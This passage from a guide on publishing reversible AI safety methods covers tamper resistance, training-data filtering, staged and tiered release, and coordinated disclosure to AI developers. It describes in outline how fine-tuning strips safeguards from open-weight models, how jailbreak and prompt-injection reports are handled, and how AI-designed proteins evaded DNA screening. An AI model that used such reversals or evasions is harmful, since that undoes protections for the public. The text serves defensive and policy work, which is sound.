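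Most of the models in *TamperBench* had 8 billion parameters or fewer. In preliminary tests, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to alter, so size alone doesn't seem to protect a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, calls safeguards of this kind promising but early-stage and technically demanding.

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), unlearning techniques have tended to hide this knowledge rather than remove it, and researchers have broken leading ones by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Even if the knowledge is gone, a user can supply it in the prompt.

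### Filtering the training data

The strongest built-in barrier so far comes from keeping dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used a list of keywords to pick out documents that might concern biological threats, then removed those that a classifier rated unsafe. More than 90% of documents contained too few keywords to need the classifier, so the filtering took less than 1% as much computing as the training. To let through less of the dangerous material, the researchers also tried a stricter version in which they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords picked out, about 8% of the total.

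The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to 10,000 steps of relearning as models with safeguards added after training. The barrier is easier to overcome than that comparison suggests. The attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run many more. They expect suitable training data to be harder to get than computing power. The research dataset they used to simulate the attack belongs to a collection that cost over $200,000 to make, and it contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge. Nobody yet knows how much genuine material an attacker would need.

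If data is the main obstacle, publishing the documents that a filter removed would remove much of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but, as a precaution, withheld their dataset of filtered training data. This makes the material harder to obtain, but a skilled reader could still find it by running the code on similar public text.

Filtering also did not stop models from answering questions about biological threats well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, a second defence that trains a model so that harmful material disrupts its internal processing, resisted this. But no defence, alone or combined with others, withstood both further training and supplied passages together. The researchers note that a model probably adds little when its user can already find the information by searching.

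Filtering also had poor results for harmful behaviour that doesn't depend on specialist knowledge, such as producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small subset of documents, which a developer can remove, but can develop a general tendency without them. If so, filtering would do little against many reversals of safety methods. A filtered model in a malicious role might be just as willing to help with an attack, though less able to.

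*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) makes filtering more precise by removing individual tokens and leaving the rest of each document in place. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with model size. At the largest size, the filtered model was no better at predicting medical text than an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in compute. Token filtering was also ten times as robust to hostile training as a leading unlearning method.

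It is uncertain whether these gains will carry over to much larger models. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. They think filtering works better for entire fields of science than for narrow topics, but developers rarely disclose enough about their filters for anyone to compare them properly. Filtering may also be a poor fit for hacking, because defenders of computer systems need much of the same knowledge as attackers.

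### What friction costs

Barriers hinder legitimate users too. On common health questions, Rathi and Radford's filtered model was about a tenth as likely as an ordinary model to answer correctly. The experiment was designed to have this effect, but a developer who removed a field of biology would also make the model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Safety researchers need to train models freely, so a barrier that works against attackers will also make it harder to study attacks or build better defences. The provider of a hosted model can make exceptions for people it trusts, but the developer of an open-weight model has to set the same barriers for everybody.

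Tamper resistance also protects only the released model. If authors publish a safety method along with a tamper-resistant model, a malicious actor can still apply the method to an ordinary model. Tamper resistance therefore reduces the risk from the weights but not the risk from the paper, and authors should say which risk they are trying to reduce.

A weak barrier can do more harm than none if it persuades people to release something they would otherwise have kept back. Henderson and colleagues list over-confidence among the risks of their own method. Suppose that publishing a method would add one unit of harm through misuse and prevent 0.8 units through better safety. Without a barrier, the authors should withhold it. If they believe that a barrier will stop half of the added misuse, the sum becomes

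0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

and publication appears to reduce harm. If the barrier really stops only a tenth, the sum is

0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1

and publication increases it. The barrier has to stop more than a fifth of the added misuse to justify publication. It also mustn't put off too many developers. If it makes the method so inconvenient that the benefit falls from 0.8 to 0.4, publication does harm even when the barrier stops half the misuse.

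Authors can estimate how publication would affect harm twice, once assuming the barrier to misuse works as well as they hope and once assuming there is no barrier. If publication reduces harm in both cases, a barrier that takes little effort to add is still worth including, and its exact strength doesn't matter much. If publication is justified only when the barrier works, somebody outside the team should try to break it before publication, using the kind of access a malicious actor would have. For a method that works on open-weight models, that means giving the testers the weights and enough time to train them.

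## Choosing what to release, to whom and when

After making a method as hard to misuse as they can, authors still have to decide how to publish it. They can release some parts and withhold others, share sensitive parts only with people they have vetted, or delay publication. Deciding separately for each part is easier than deciding for the whole paper, because different parts are useful to different people.

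### What each part gives its readers

The table shows what each part of a typical safety paper offers a malicious actor, a defender who wants safer models, and a replicator (a researcher who checks whether the reported result is true).

| Part | Malicious actor | Defender | Replicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | Learns that a reversal may exist | Learns of a new defence | Knows which claim to test |
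| Detailed results | Learns where safeguards are weakest | Can judge whether to adopt the method | Has numbers to compare |
| Code | Saves programming time | Saves programming time | Can repeat the procedure exactly |
| Data | May get harmful content, or material for a reversal | Can adapt the method to other models | Can look for errors and rerun the training |
| Classifier or reward model | Gets a ready-made judge of what is harmful | Gets a working filter | Can check its scores |
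| Weights of the safer model | Gains little if the original is already public | Gets a finished product | Can test the model directly |

Defenders are often numerous and unknown to the authors, so authors usually have to publish what defenders need. Replicators are few and have no reason to hide who they are, so authors can deal with them privately. A replicator may need every part of the work, including the one part that might be enough for a malicious actor.

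Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers can make a release favour defence by putting extra work into defensive tools and publishing those in preference to the rest. They also warn that a paper without code often prompts other people to write some, which weakens the protection that withholding it was meant to provide.

Withholding one item achieves little if readers can rebuild it from what is released. Suppose a reward model took $50,000 of paid human judgements and $200 of computing to make (both figures are invented). If the authors publish the judgements and the training code but withhold the reward model, a malicious actor can train one for about $200. If they withhold the judgements as well, the actor must spend about $50,000 or find a substitute. Before withholding an item, authors should work out the cheapest way to recreate it from everything else they plan to release.

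### The disclosure ladder

In July 2026 Navaie proposed a "disclosure ladder" with four levels, as part of his stricter standards for alignment research:

- At L0, public, authors release the code, the data where the law allows, the software used for evaluation, the overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain.
- At L1, public with redactions, they remove prompts, weights or attack details that would make a reader more capable of harm, and record why.
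- At L2, controlled access, they share sensitive material with vetted outsiders, such as replicators or people who will try to break the method, under agreed terms.
- At L3, delayed release, they announce now that the material exists and why they are holding it, and release it when the risk has fallen or protections are in place.

Navaie wants authors to disclose the evidence for a claim even when they withhold the means of acting on it. He compares this with drug companies, which keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish their trial plans and the side effects they found.

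The four levels control different aspects of a release, so they don't form a single scale of strictness. Redaction determines what readers get, controlled access determines who gets it, and delay determines when. Authors can combine them, for example by giving a file to vetted replicators now and to everyone in two years. They can also delete material that nobody needs, which is not one of the four levels.

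### Placing a method on the ladder

Suppose a team has built a reward model that scores answers for harmlessness and has used it to make an open-weight chatbot safer. The training data are 20,000 harmful requests, each with a harmless and a harmful answer, and people's judgements of which is better. The team has also confirmed, on a harmless substitute, that someone could reverse the method. It might place the parts like this:

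| Part | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | L0 | Developers need it, and researchers already know that rewards can be reversed |
| Results on safety | L0 | Readers need them to judge the method, and they don't help with a reversal |
| Results of the reversal test | L1 | Readers should know that the reversal works, but not which settings worked best |
| Training code | L0 | Similar code is already public |
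| Data | L1 for a sample, L2 for the rest | The full set contains harmful answers and would let readers rebuild the reward model |
| Reward model | L2 | It contains the judgement of harmfulness that a reversal needs |
| Weights of the safer chatbot | L0 | The less safe original is already public |

The hardest decision is how to release the reward model. Small developers would gain most from having it as a ready-made filter, but they may be the least able to pass vetting. The team could instead run it as a hosted service with a usage limit. But a developer screening a busy product needs many scores, as does a malicious actor training a model, so a limit low enough to stop the malicious actor would also shut out the developer.

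A lot depends on what is already available. If another group has released an equally accurate reward model, restricting this one inconveniences developers without protecting anyone, so the team should publish it. If the reward model is the first to cover some dangerous field, the case for L2 is much stronger, and the team might also want to exclude that subject from the data sample.

Role assignment belongs at L0 in every part, since a paper that redacted the role descriptions would leave developers with nothing to adopt.

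### Who decides on a restriction

Navaie worries that authors could use information hazards as an excuse to withhold material, so he also proposes that a committee consider each restriction. It would have at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. When the relevant knowledge is proprietary, a company can use its own safety team in place of the outside expert, but it must still name an external reviewer if the paper claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. When people will rely on a claim to deploy a system or make policy, Navaie wants a standing body that keeps minutes, similar to the boards that review the ethics of medical research.

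The committee fills in and signs a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale?
2. How plausible is this, and how much harm would it do?
3. Could redaction, aggregation or controlled access reduce the risk?
4. Which level of the ladder applies?
5. On what date, or under what condition, will the committee consider a wider release?

For the reward model in the example, the committee might identify the likely misusers as people with moderate programming skills who want a chatbot for fraud or abuse. It might judge that misuse is plausible but would add only modest harm, since such people can already download altered models. Controlled access is practical because only a few replicators need the file. The committee would then choose L2 and agree to review the decision after a year, or sooner if someone publishes a comparable reward model.

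The committee has a reason to refuse the restriction if any of the five answers is missing, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to withhold something.

A public log then records the level, the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed. The paper also names these members, so that critics know whom to question. Anyone can appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee wasn't independent enough, or the restriction has continued past its date. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the first decision.

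The procedure has a gap that matters a good deal for reversible methods. The committee meets only when someone proposes a restriction, so a team that sees no danger in its work publishes without consulting anybody. Because of the unilateralist's curse, these over-optimistic teams are the most likely to publish something harmful. A conference could close the gap by asking every team with a reversible method for the first two answers, including teams that want to release everything.

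The log can also create an attention hazard, since a malicious reader can learn from it that somebody found a file worth hiding. Navaie keeps the entries brief for this reason, and a vague category such as "training data" reveals very little. For most safety papers the risk seems worth taking, because readers would notice the missing files anyway.

All this is a proposal by one author, Navaie, who describes it as well specified but not validated. Two people applied his guide for scoring papers to three papers and got similar results, but he hasn't tested the committee. He lists a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory as a future step. He doesn't expect laboratories to adopt the code on their own, because it would put them at a disadvantage to competitors that didn't. He looks instead to regulators, conferences that would make it a condition of acceptance, and funders that would pay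 for outside checks.

### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI tried a staged release with GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email and flood social media with abuse. It released the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion, in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

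OpenAI used the time to prepare defences. In May it published a collection of text from all four versions, so that other people could train detectors on the output of models they couldn't yet download. Four partner institutions studied the larger versions early, either under a non-commercial legal agreement, through a secure interface that returned only text, or both. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute examined how terrorists and extremists might misuse the model. A group at Cornell University studied how people respond to generated text, and found that each increase in model size did less to make the text harder for people to detect.

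OpenAI also monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some people there discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no clear sign of large-scale misuse or of anyone sharing malicious code. These people showed little technical understanding, and Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the first announcement had drawn their interest. If so, the coverage created some of the attention OpenAI wanted to avoid.

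It is hard to tell from this whether the delay did any good. Misuse would probably be low if defenders had used the time well, but also if GPT-2 was never much use to malicious actors. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't rule out secret work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but decided against it after talking to other researchers. The two students at Brown University published theirs, so Leahy's decision couldn't keep such a model private. One of the two, Aaron Gokaslan, told Shevlane and Dafoe that researchers who find software flaws often wait only about a month before making them public. OpenAI conceded in its final report that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, because it had already described GPT-2 and released a smaller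 version, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

The developers of the fake-news generator Grover argued for openness, partly because they thought malicious actors could easily build their own model and that secrecy was ineffective. They still released it in stages, publishing the code with the paper, giving the larger weights to researchers who asked by email, and making those weights public several months later. Solaiman and colleagues cite Grover as an example of the cautious approach they favoured. The two teams disagreed more about why to release a model than about how to do it.

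Richard Socher, the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, argued for open release from two opposite premises. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, he first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of a model because, he said, such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published one in full, he said that they were dangerous and that this made openness more important. Either claim might be true, but a reviewer who hears such arguments could usefully ask what finding would have persuaded the authors to withhold the work.

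OpenAI could stage the release of GPT-2 by model size because larger models generally write better. A safety method has no equivalent sizes, but its authors can release it in parts. They might first publish the idea and a tool for detecting the reversal, then the code, and last the reward model or classifier. The delay between stages is useful only if someone uses it, for example to study the method's social effects. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) says substantial research on social effects takes several weeks to several years, and that there is no standard length for a staged release.

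Staged release also requires good security. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model before releasing the weights. Someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A team that announces a six-month delay should therefore consider what it would do if the files leaked in the second week.

### Tiered access in biology

Biologists have gone further than machine-learning researchers in giving vetted people access to dangerous results. Companies that make DNA to order use screening software to catch requests for dangerous proteins. Wittmann and colleagues, working only on computers, reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of such proteins, including the poison ricin, that the software missed. Their examples help companies repair the software but could also help a malicious actor get past unrepaired software.

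The team had worked in confidence with the companies and other organisations for ten months, and withheld the findings until the companies had widely adopted the repairs. It then had to decide what to publish. According to *When AI Meets Biology*, a post by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, the team consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some wanted everything public so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some wanted restraint.

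The team published the paper and entrusted the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. The material has several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to what they will receive, which includes a promise not to share it.

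The rules also provide for opening the material when the risk has fallen and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the storage and the reviews indefinitely. The editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, and Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard.

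The tiers restrict access to the details but not to the general finding. Microsoft Research lists a preprint on the project's process, results and recommendations dated December 2024, ten months before the *Science* paper. This division makes sense if the general finding mostly alerts defenders and the details mostly help attackers.

Microsoft's post doesn't give figures for how many people have applied, how many the committee refused or how long a decision takes, so outsiders can't yet judge how well the vetting works. An approved scientist can leak a file or lose it to a thief, so no review can guarantee that only legitimate scientists get access, although the post says that this one does. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking or losing a file, the chance of this happening at least once is about 10% with ten recipients and 40% with 50.

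Researchers can reduce this risk by letting approved people use the material without giving them a copy. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes tiers of access to the tools, and argues that managed access also provides a basis for overseeing how people use them. Safety researchers could do the same with a reward model by running it on their own computers and letting replicators send it test cases. The researchers could then see whether someone was checking the published results or trying to train a model. However, replicators could not look inside the reward model, which some checks require.

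### Redactions that others can reconstruct

A redaction works only until readers can replace what was removed. Malicious actors can do this more easily than replicators because they can use any settings that work, whereas a replicator checking a reported figure has to recreate the original settings closely. Removing settings from a paper may therefore hinder checking more than misuse.

A team can test a redaction before relying on it by giving the edited paper, a computing budget and an AI coding agent to a capable colleague who hasn't seen the work. The colleague then tries to work out the missing part on a harmless version of the problem. If they succeed within a weekend, the redaction is of little use, and the team should publish the part or withhold more. If they are still stuck after a month, the redaction will probably hold back most readers for a while, although a better coding agent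 could shorten that time.

### Access lists that favour the well connected

The partners that got GPT-2 early were all American universities or institutes, and each agreement took a long time to negotiate. OpenAI may well have had good reasons for choosing them, but a researcher at a small university abroad, without a lawyer, would have had trouble joining. Asking for an affiliation, as IBBIS does, could also make access harder for independent researchers. Navaie expects this problem with his own code and wants funders to pay for computing and outside checks by researchers with few resources.

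Unfair access lists can also weaken the evidence, because a researcher who depends on a company for access may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors can report unflattering output without fear of losing theirs. A single research team can't set up such a board, but it can ask someone outside the project to handle requests. It can also publish its criteria, accept a reference from an established researcher instead of an affiliation, and promise an answer within a few weeks.

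### Restrictions that never expire

If the only way to get a restricted file is to write to the first author, the file may become unavailable within a few years without anyone having decided that it should. Students graduate, grants run out and email addresses stop working. To reduce this risk, teams can leave the material with a university archive or a safety institute and name the person who will decide on requests after them.

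Navaie's date for reconsideration helps only if somebody acts on it, so the team should say in advance what happens if nobody does. A restriction on code with little potential for harm could lapse, while one on data that would remain dangerous for decades should continue until a committee has met. Setting a date also shouldn't commit the team to publishing, because the risk may have grown by then. For example, a reward model that was of little use for improving the chatbots of 2026 might be more useful with later ones.

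### Secrecy that hides weak results

When authors withhold the evidence for a claim, readers can't tell a strong result from a weak one. Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers for transparency on a scale from 0 to 2. Two of them, on safety evaluation and on attacking models to find their faults, scored 0 for both transparency and independent checks. Readers of either paper would have had to take a good deal on trust. Such papers often have good reasons to withhold material, and a low score doesn't mean that their results are wrong. Navaie also chose the papers himself, so these two can't represent the field.

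Reviewers can look at what a team has withheld. Figures showing how well a safety method works seldom help a malicious actor, so a team that withholds them as an information hazard should have to explain how they could. The same is true of failed experiments and comparisons with older methods. If a team says that the reversal is too dangerous to describe, a reviewer can ask to see the test in confidence, because a team can gain attention by exaggerating the danger of its work as well as its benefits.

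Navaie suggests several safeguards. Authors would state any special access they had that a replicator would lack. They would also publish a hash of each important file, which is a short string of characters computed from its contents. Even a small change to the file produces a different hash, so a replicator who later receives a withheld file can use the hash to check whether it is the original, though not whether it is any good.

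He would also have outsiders check a fixed share of the most important safety claims, chosen by lottery so that a laboratory can't steer them away from its weaker work. If the lottery picks one claim in ten and a check exposes a hollow claim 80% of the time, a laboratory has an 8% chance of being caught if it publishes one hollow paper and a 57% chance if it publishes ten. The checks would therefore be a stronger deterrent to a large laboratory that publishes often than to a small team with a single paper.

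## Notifying affected developers before publication

Before publishing a safety method that could be reversed, authors can privately warn any company able to protect people against the reversal, so that it has time to do so. Computer security has a well-tested routine for such warnings, called coordinated disclosure, but it suits some reversible safety methods much better than others.

### How coordinated disclosure works

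In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a software flaw privately to the maker, or vendor, and publishes an account of it once a corrected version, known as a patch, is out or a deadline has passed. Without a deadline, a vendor would have little reason to hurry. Organisations that handle many reports announce their deadlines in advance:

- Google Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If a vendor fixes the flaw in that time, the team waits another 30 days for users to install the patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the vendor gets seven days instead of 90.
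- Google's company-wide policy also sets 90 days, but allows up to 14 more when the vendor has scheduled a patch for a particular day.
- CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between researchers and vendors. It may publish earlier or later in special cases, for example when a repair would mean changing an established standard.

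Google Project Zero (2019) reported that it had extended its disclosure deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. One extension, to 216 days, was for the processor design flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The team says its firm deadlines made vendors respond faster, and reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also been trying out an earlier public notice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team names the vendor, the product and the date the deadline expires, but gives no details of the flaw (Willis, 2025). Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page was still listing new reports in late 2026. Safety researchers should be wary of copying this practice. An attacker learns little from hearing that an operating system has a flaw somewhere, but a notice that named a reversible safety method could give away the idea.

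### Where a reversible method differs

A software flaw is in a particular product, which its vendor can patch, but a reversible safety method may not be specific to any product. If a method for training models to be honest also works for training them to deceive, it would work on any model that someone can retrain. The affected developers would then include everyone who has released an open-weight model. Telling all of them in confidence would come close to publishing, and none of them could patch the copies already downloaded.

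A delay is useful if somebody will use the time to reduce the harm. Let m be the harm per day from the published reversal while nobody has blocked it, b the benefit per day of having the method public, and T the number of days a provider needs to block the reversal after learning of it. If the provider learns of it from the paper, misuse does mT units of harm before the block is in place. If the authors warn the provider and wait T days, they prevent that harm but lose bT units of benefit. The gain from waiting is therefore

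(m − b)T

With invented values of m = 3, b = 1 and T = 60, waiting saves 120 units. If nobody can block the reversal, the formula is the same but m never falls. When m is greater than b, the authors shouldn't publish even after T days. When b is greater than m, each day of waiting loses some of the benefit. Real rates change over time, so a delay could still help if, for example, someone was about to finish a tool for detecting the reversal.

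Different recipients can do different things with a warning:

| Recipient | What it can do before publication | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Restrict the setting that the reversal needs, screen what customers submit and watch accounts for signs of misuse | Protect models that others run |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Change a model it has not yet released | Change copies already downloaded |
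| Model hub, such as Hugging Face | Prepare to label or remove models altered with the method | Recall copies or police other sites |
| Maker of training software | Change risky default settings and warn users | Stop people from using old versions |

Notifying developers mostly just delays the paper if instructions for the reversal are already public, or if the reversal works only on private copies of existing models. Each developer notified could also leak the finding or press the authors to soften it.

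### What AI companies accept reports about

Authors who want to notify developers may struggle to find anyone who will accept a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies whose products have substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, then looked for policies on bug-reporting platforms, the web and each company's own site. They found no public reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

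The researchers divided the AI-related text from those 48 companies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled a random sample of 100, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.816. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the two agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. They achieved about 82% of the possible agreement beyond chance, which is high. One researcher then labelled the remaining passages alone.

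The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded reports about some of the main types of problem:

| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model or its secrets) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting the training data) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input) | 10 | 4 |
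| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards) | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (presenting false information as fact) | 1 | 6 |

Companies were much more willing to receive reports about access to data than about how a model behaves. Seven companies described the behaviour as expected, eight wanted more evidence of a security impact, and five objected that researchers couldn't reproduce the problem consistently. OpenAI argued that problems with model behaviour are not separate flaws that it can fix directly, and Google argued that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible. The companies' reasons for excluding a problem would often apply to a reversible safety method too.

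A company with these exclusions may still act on a report. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Cohere, excluded AI problems from their reward programmes but offered another form or address for reporting them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had fixed a prompt-injection flaw although its policy didn't mention AI. Piao and colleagues read public policies, so they couldn't tell how companies handle the reports they receive. Model providers, which safety researchers most often need to contact, were also better prepared than the rest, and only 8% had no channel.

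Authors can improve their chances of having a report accepted by describing what the reversal lets someone do to the company's service. AI problems were accepted 91% of the time when policies defined them by the security goal they violated, such as keeping customers' data separate. "Customers can use your training service to remove this safeguard" is therefore a better opening than "our method works backwards", provided the authors have shown it's true.

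### Proposals for reporting flaws

In 2024 Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, which would extend the disclosure practice used in computer security to AI problems that are not security vulnerabilities. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues drew on that work to build a reporting system in *FLARE-AI* (2026). They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A reversal that works through a company's training service easily fits this definition, but one that works only on private copies fits less well because no company runs the affected system.

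Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers had asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws that affected several developers. Reporting such a flaw often meant filling in several forms with different questions, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure and three allowed anonymous reports. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to their competitors, so a researcher who tells one company can't assume that the others will hear.

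FLARE-AI lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to many developers, coordinators and databases at once. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. The system doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. By June 2026 it had a public demonstration and several organisations had promised to connect to it, but nobody had measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. It should save time when a flaw affects many hosted models. For a reversal that few people know about, researchers should still choose recipients one by one, because the system makes it as easy to send the report to dozens of organisations as to two.

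### Legal protection for researchers

A researcher who reports a problem may also be admitting that they broke a company's terms of service. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that AI companies discouraged safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed flaws. They wanted a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection at the time.

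Legal protection for researchers has improved since, but it has gaps. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that it would stop seeking criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, announced a framework in January that CyberScoop describes as an attempt to give similar protection to AI researchers, including those who study safety. Companies that adopt it promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action against it and waive some restrictive terms of service. They also promise to support the researcher if someone else makes a legal claim over authorised work.

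The framework is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Someone who tests one company's model through another company's product may therefore need permission from both. HackerOne didn't say in its announcement which AI developers had adopted the framework. In June 2026, Longpre and colleagues still described safe harbours as essential. Researchers should check each company's current terms before they test a reversal on its service.

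### When a repair is possible

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) describes six flaws in Keras and Skops, two software packages for saving and loading models. An attacker could use any of these flaws to make a model file that runs code on the computer of whoever opens it. Such flaws are well suited to coordinated disclosure. The researchers reported each one privately, helped the maintainers design and test repairs, and agreed with them when to publish details that could help an attacker. They also sent the complete draft to Google, Keras, Hugging Face and Skops before circulating it more widely.

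One of the reports nearly failed because Google's open-source security team, which coordinates reports for Keras, decided that a repair was infeasible and closed the case. It told the researchers that the Keras team might disagree, and they wrote to the Keras team, which fixed the flaw. In another case, a researcher at the software company JFrog independently reported part of the same problem at about the same time, so keeping it secret for much longer might not have worked.

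When Keras released a version with important security fixes, not everyone switched to it. Over the next three weeks, people downloaded one version from 2023 about 1.1 million times.

### When no central repair is possible

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, had to plan for models that nobody can patch centrally. Its October 2026 benchmark measures how well eight open-weight models withstand jailbreaks. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), the consortium published an overall grade for each model, but gave results for each type of harm and each category of attack only as averages across all the models. It withheld the attack prompts, the code and the identity of the specific attacks, and keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. One of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code, which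 provides some check on the work, though a reviewer from outside the consortium would be more independent.

The model providers received notice under an existing MLCommons policy. For open-weight models, a provider could refuse publication only if its licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, and none did. This approach makes sense when a finding may embarrass the companies, since they get a warning but no general veto. MLCommons's policy is to tell developers about failures only in general terms, so that they can't train their models on the exact prompts.

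Before publication, MLCommons showed the preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and outside experts. It treated every release as irreversible and judged the material by its worst realistic harm. Child-safety experts favoured releasing more, saying that results for individual models on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these results later, but only with margins of error. It couldn't yet calculate adequate ones because its automated judge made too many mistakes and each category of harm had only 24 original prompts.

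### A procedure for giving notice

1. Decide whom to tell. List the organisations that could reduce the harm before publication, and write down what each could do. Leave out any that could do nothing. Providers of hosted models on which the reversal works usually come first, followed by model hubs and developers about to release a new open-weight model. If many companies are affected, ask CERT/CC to coordinate.

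2. Send a short private report. Name the model, its version and how users reach it, since developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details and most forms don't ask for all of them. Explain what the reversal achieves and what access it requires, demonstrate it on a harmless task and suggest a defence. Give the planned publication date and say whether any of the finding is already public. Don't attach a harmful dataset or reward model unless the recipient needs it and can keep it secure. Some material, such as child sexual abuse images, may be illegal even to possess or send, so ask the relevant authority how to report it. Read the terms of the reporting programme first, because, as CERT/CC warns, a non-disclosure agreement may have legal consequences for the reporter.

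3. Set a date. Allow 90 days if a provider has to make a repair, and up to 30 more if its customers have to install it. If the recipient can only prepare monitoring, computer-security deadlines fit poorly, and a month seems reasonable. If malicious actors are already using the reversal, allow seven days. If nobody can do anything useful, don't wait. Extend the date only for a specific step that the recipient has promised to finish by a specific day.

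4. If nobody answers within two weeks, write again through another channel, such as the team that maintains the affected product. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* gives two options for a vendor that stays silent: publish after giving it notice, or ask CERT/CC for help in reaching it. CERT/CC may decline the case, but if it accepts, it starts planning publication 45 days after the first attempt at contact. Send a final message with the publication date and keep to it, so that a company can't block a paper by ignoring its email. If the authors had planned to release some dangerous detail only after a repair, they should publish the general finding and the defence on that date and keep the detail under controlled access.

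## Writing and judging the ethics statement

Once authors have decided what to release and whom to warn, they have to explain those decisions in the paper's ethics statement, which discusses the paper's possible harms and what the authors did about them. Some venues call it an impact statement, and others use a checklist. Reviewers often have little other information about these decisions, so if the statement is vague, they can't tell a careful decision from a careless one.

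### How the requirement developed

In 2018, Hecht and colleagues called on computer scientists to disclose the possible negative consequences of their work as part of peer review. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) says the proposal was meant to make impacts more transparent and encourage researchers to look for ways to reduce harm.

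The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in machine learning, introduced a similar rule in 2020, requiring every submission to include a statement of broader impact that covered both good and bad outcomes. The instructions were short and somewhat confusing. The organisers said in one place that they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement, and in another that they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers who submitted theoretical work could simply write that they foresaw no consequences for society.

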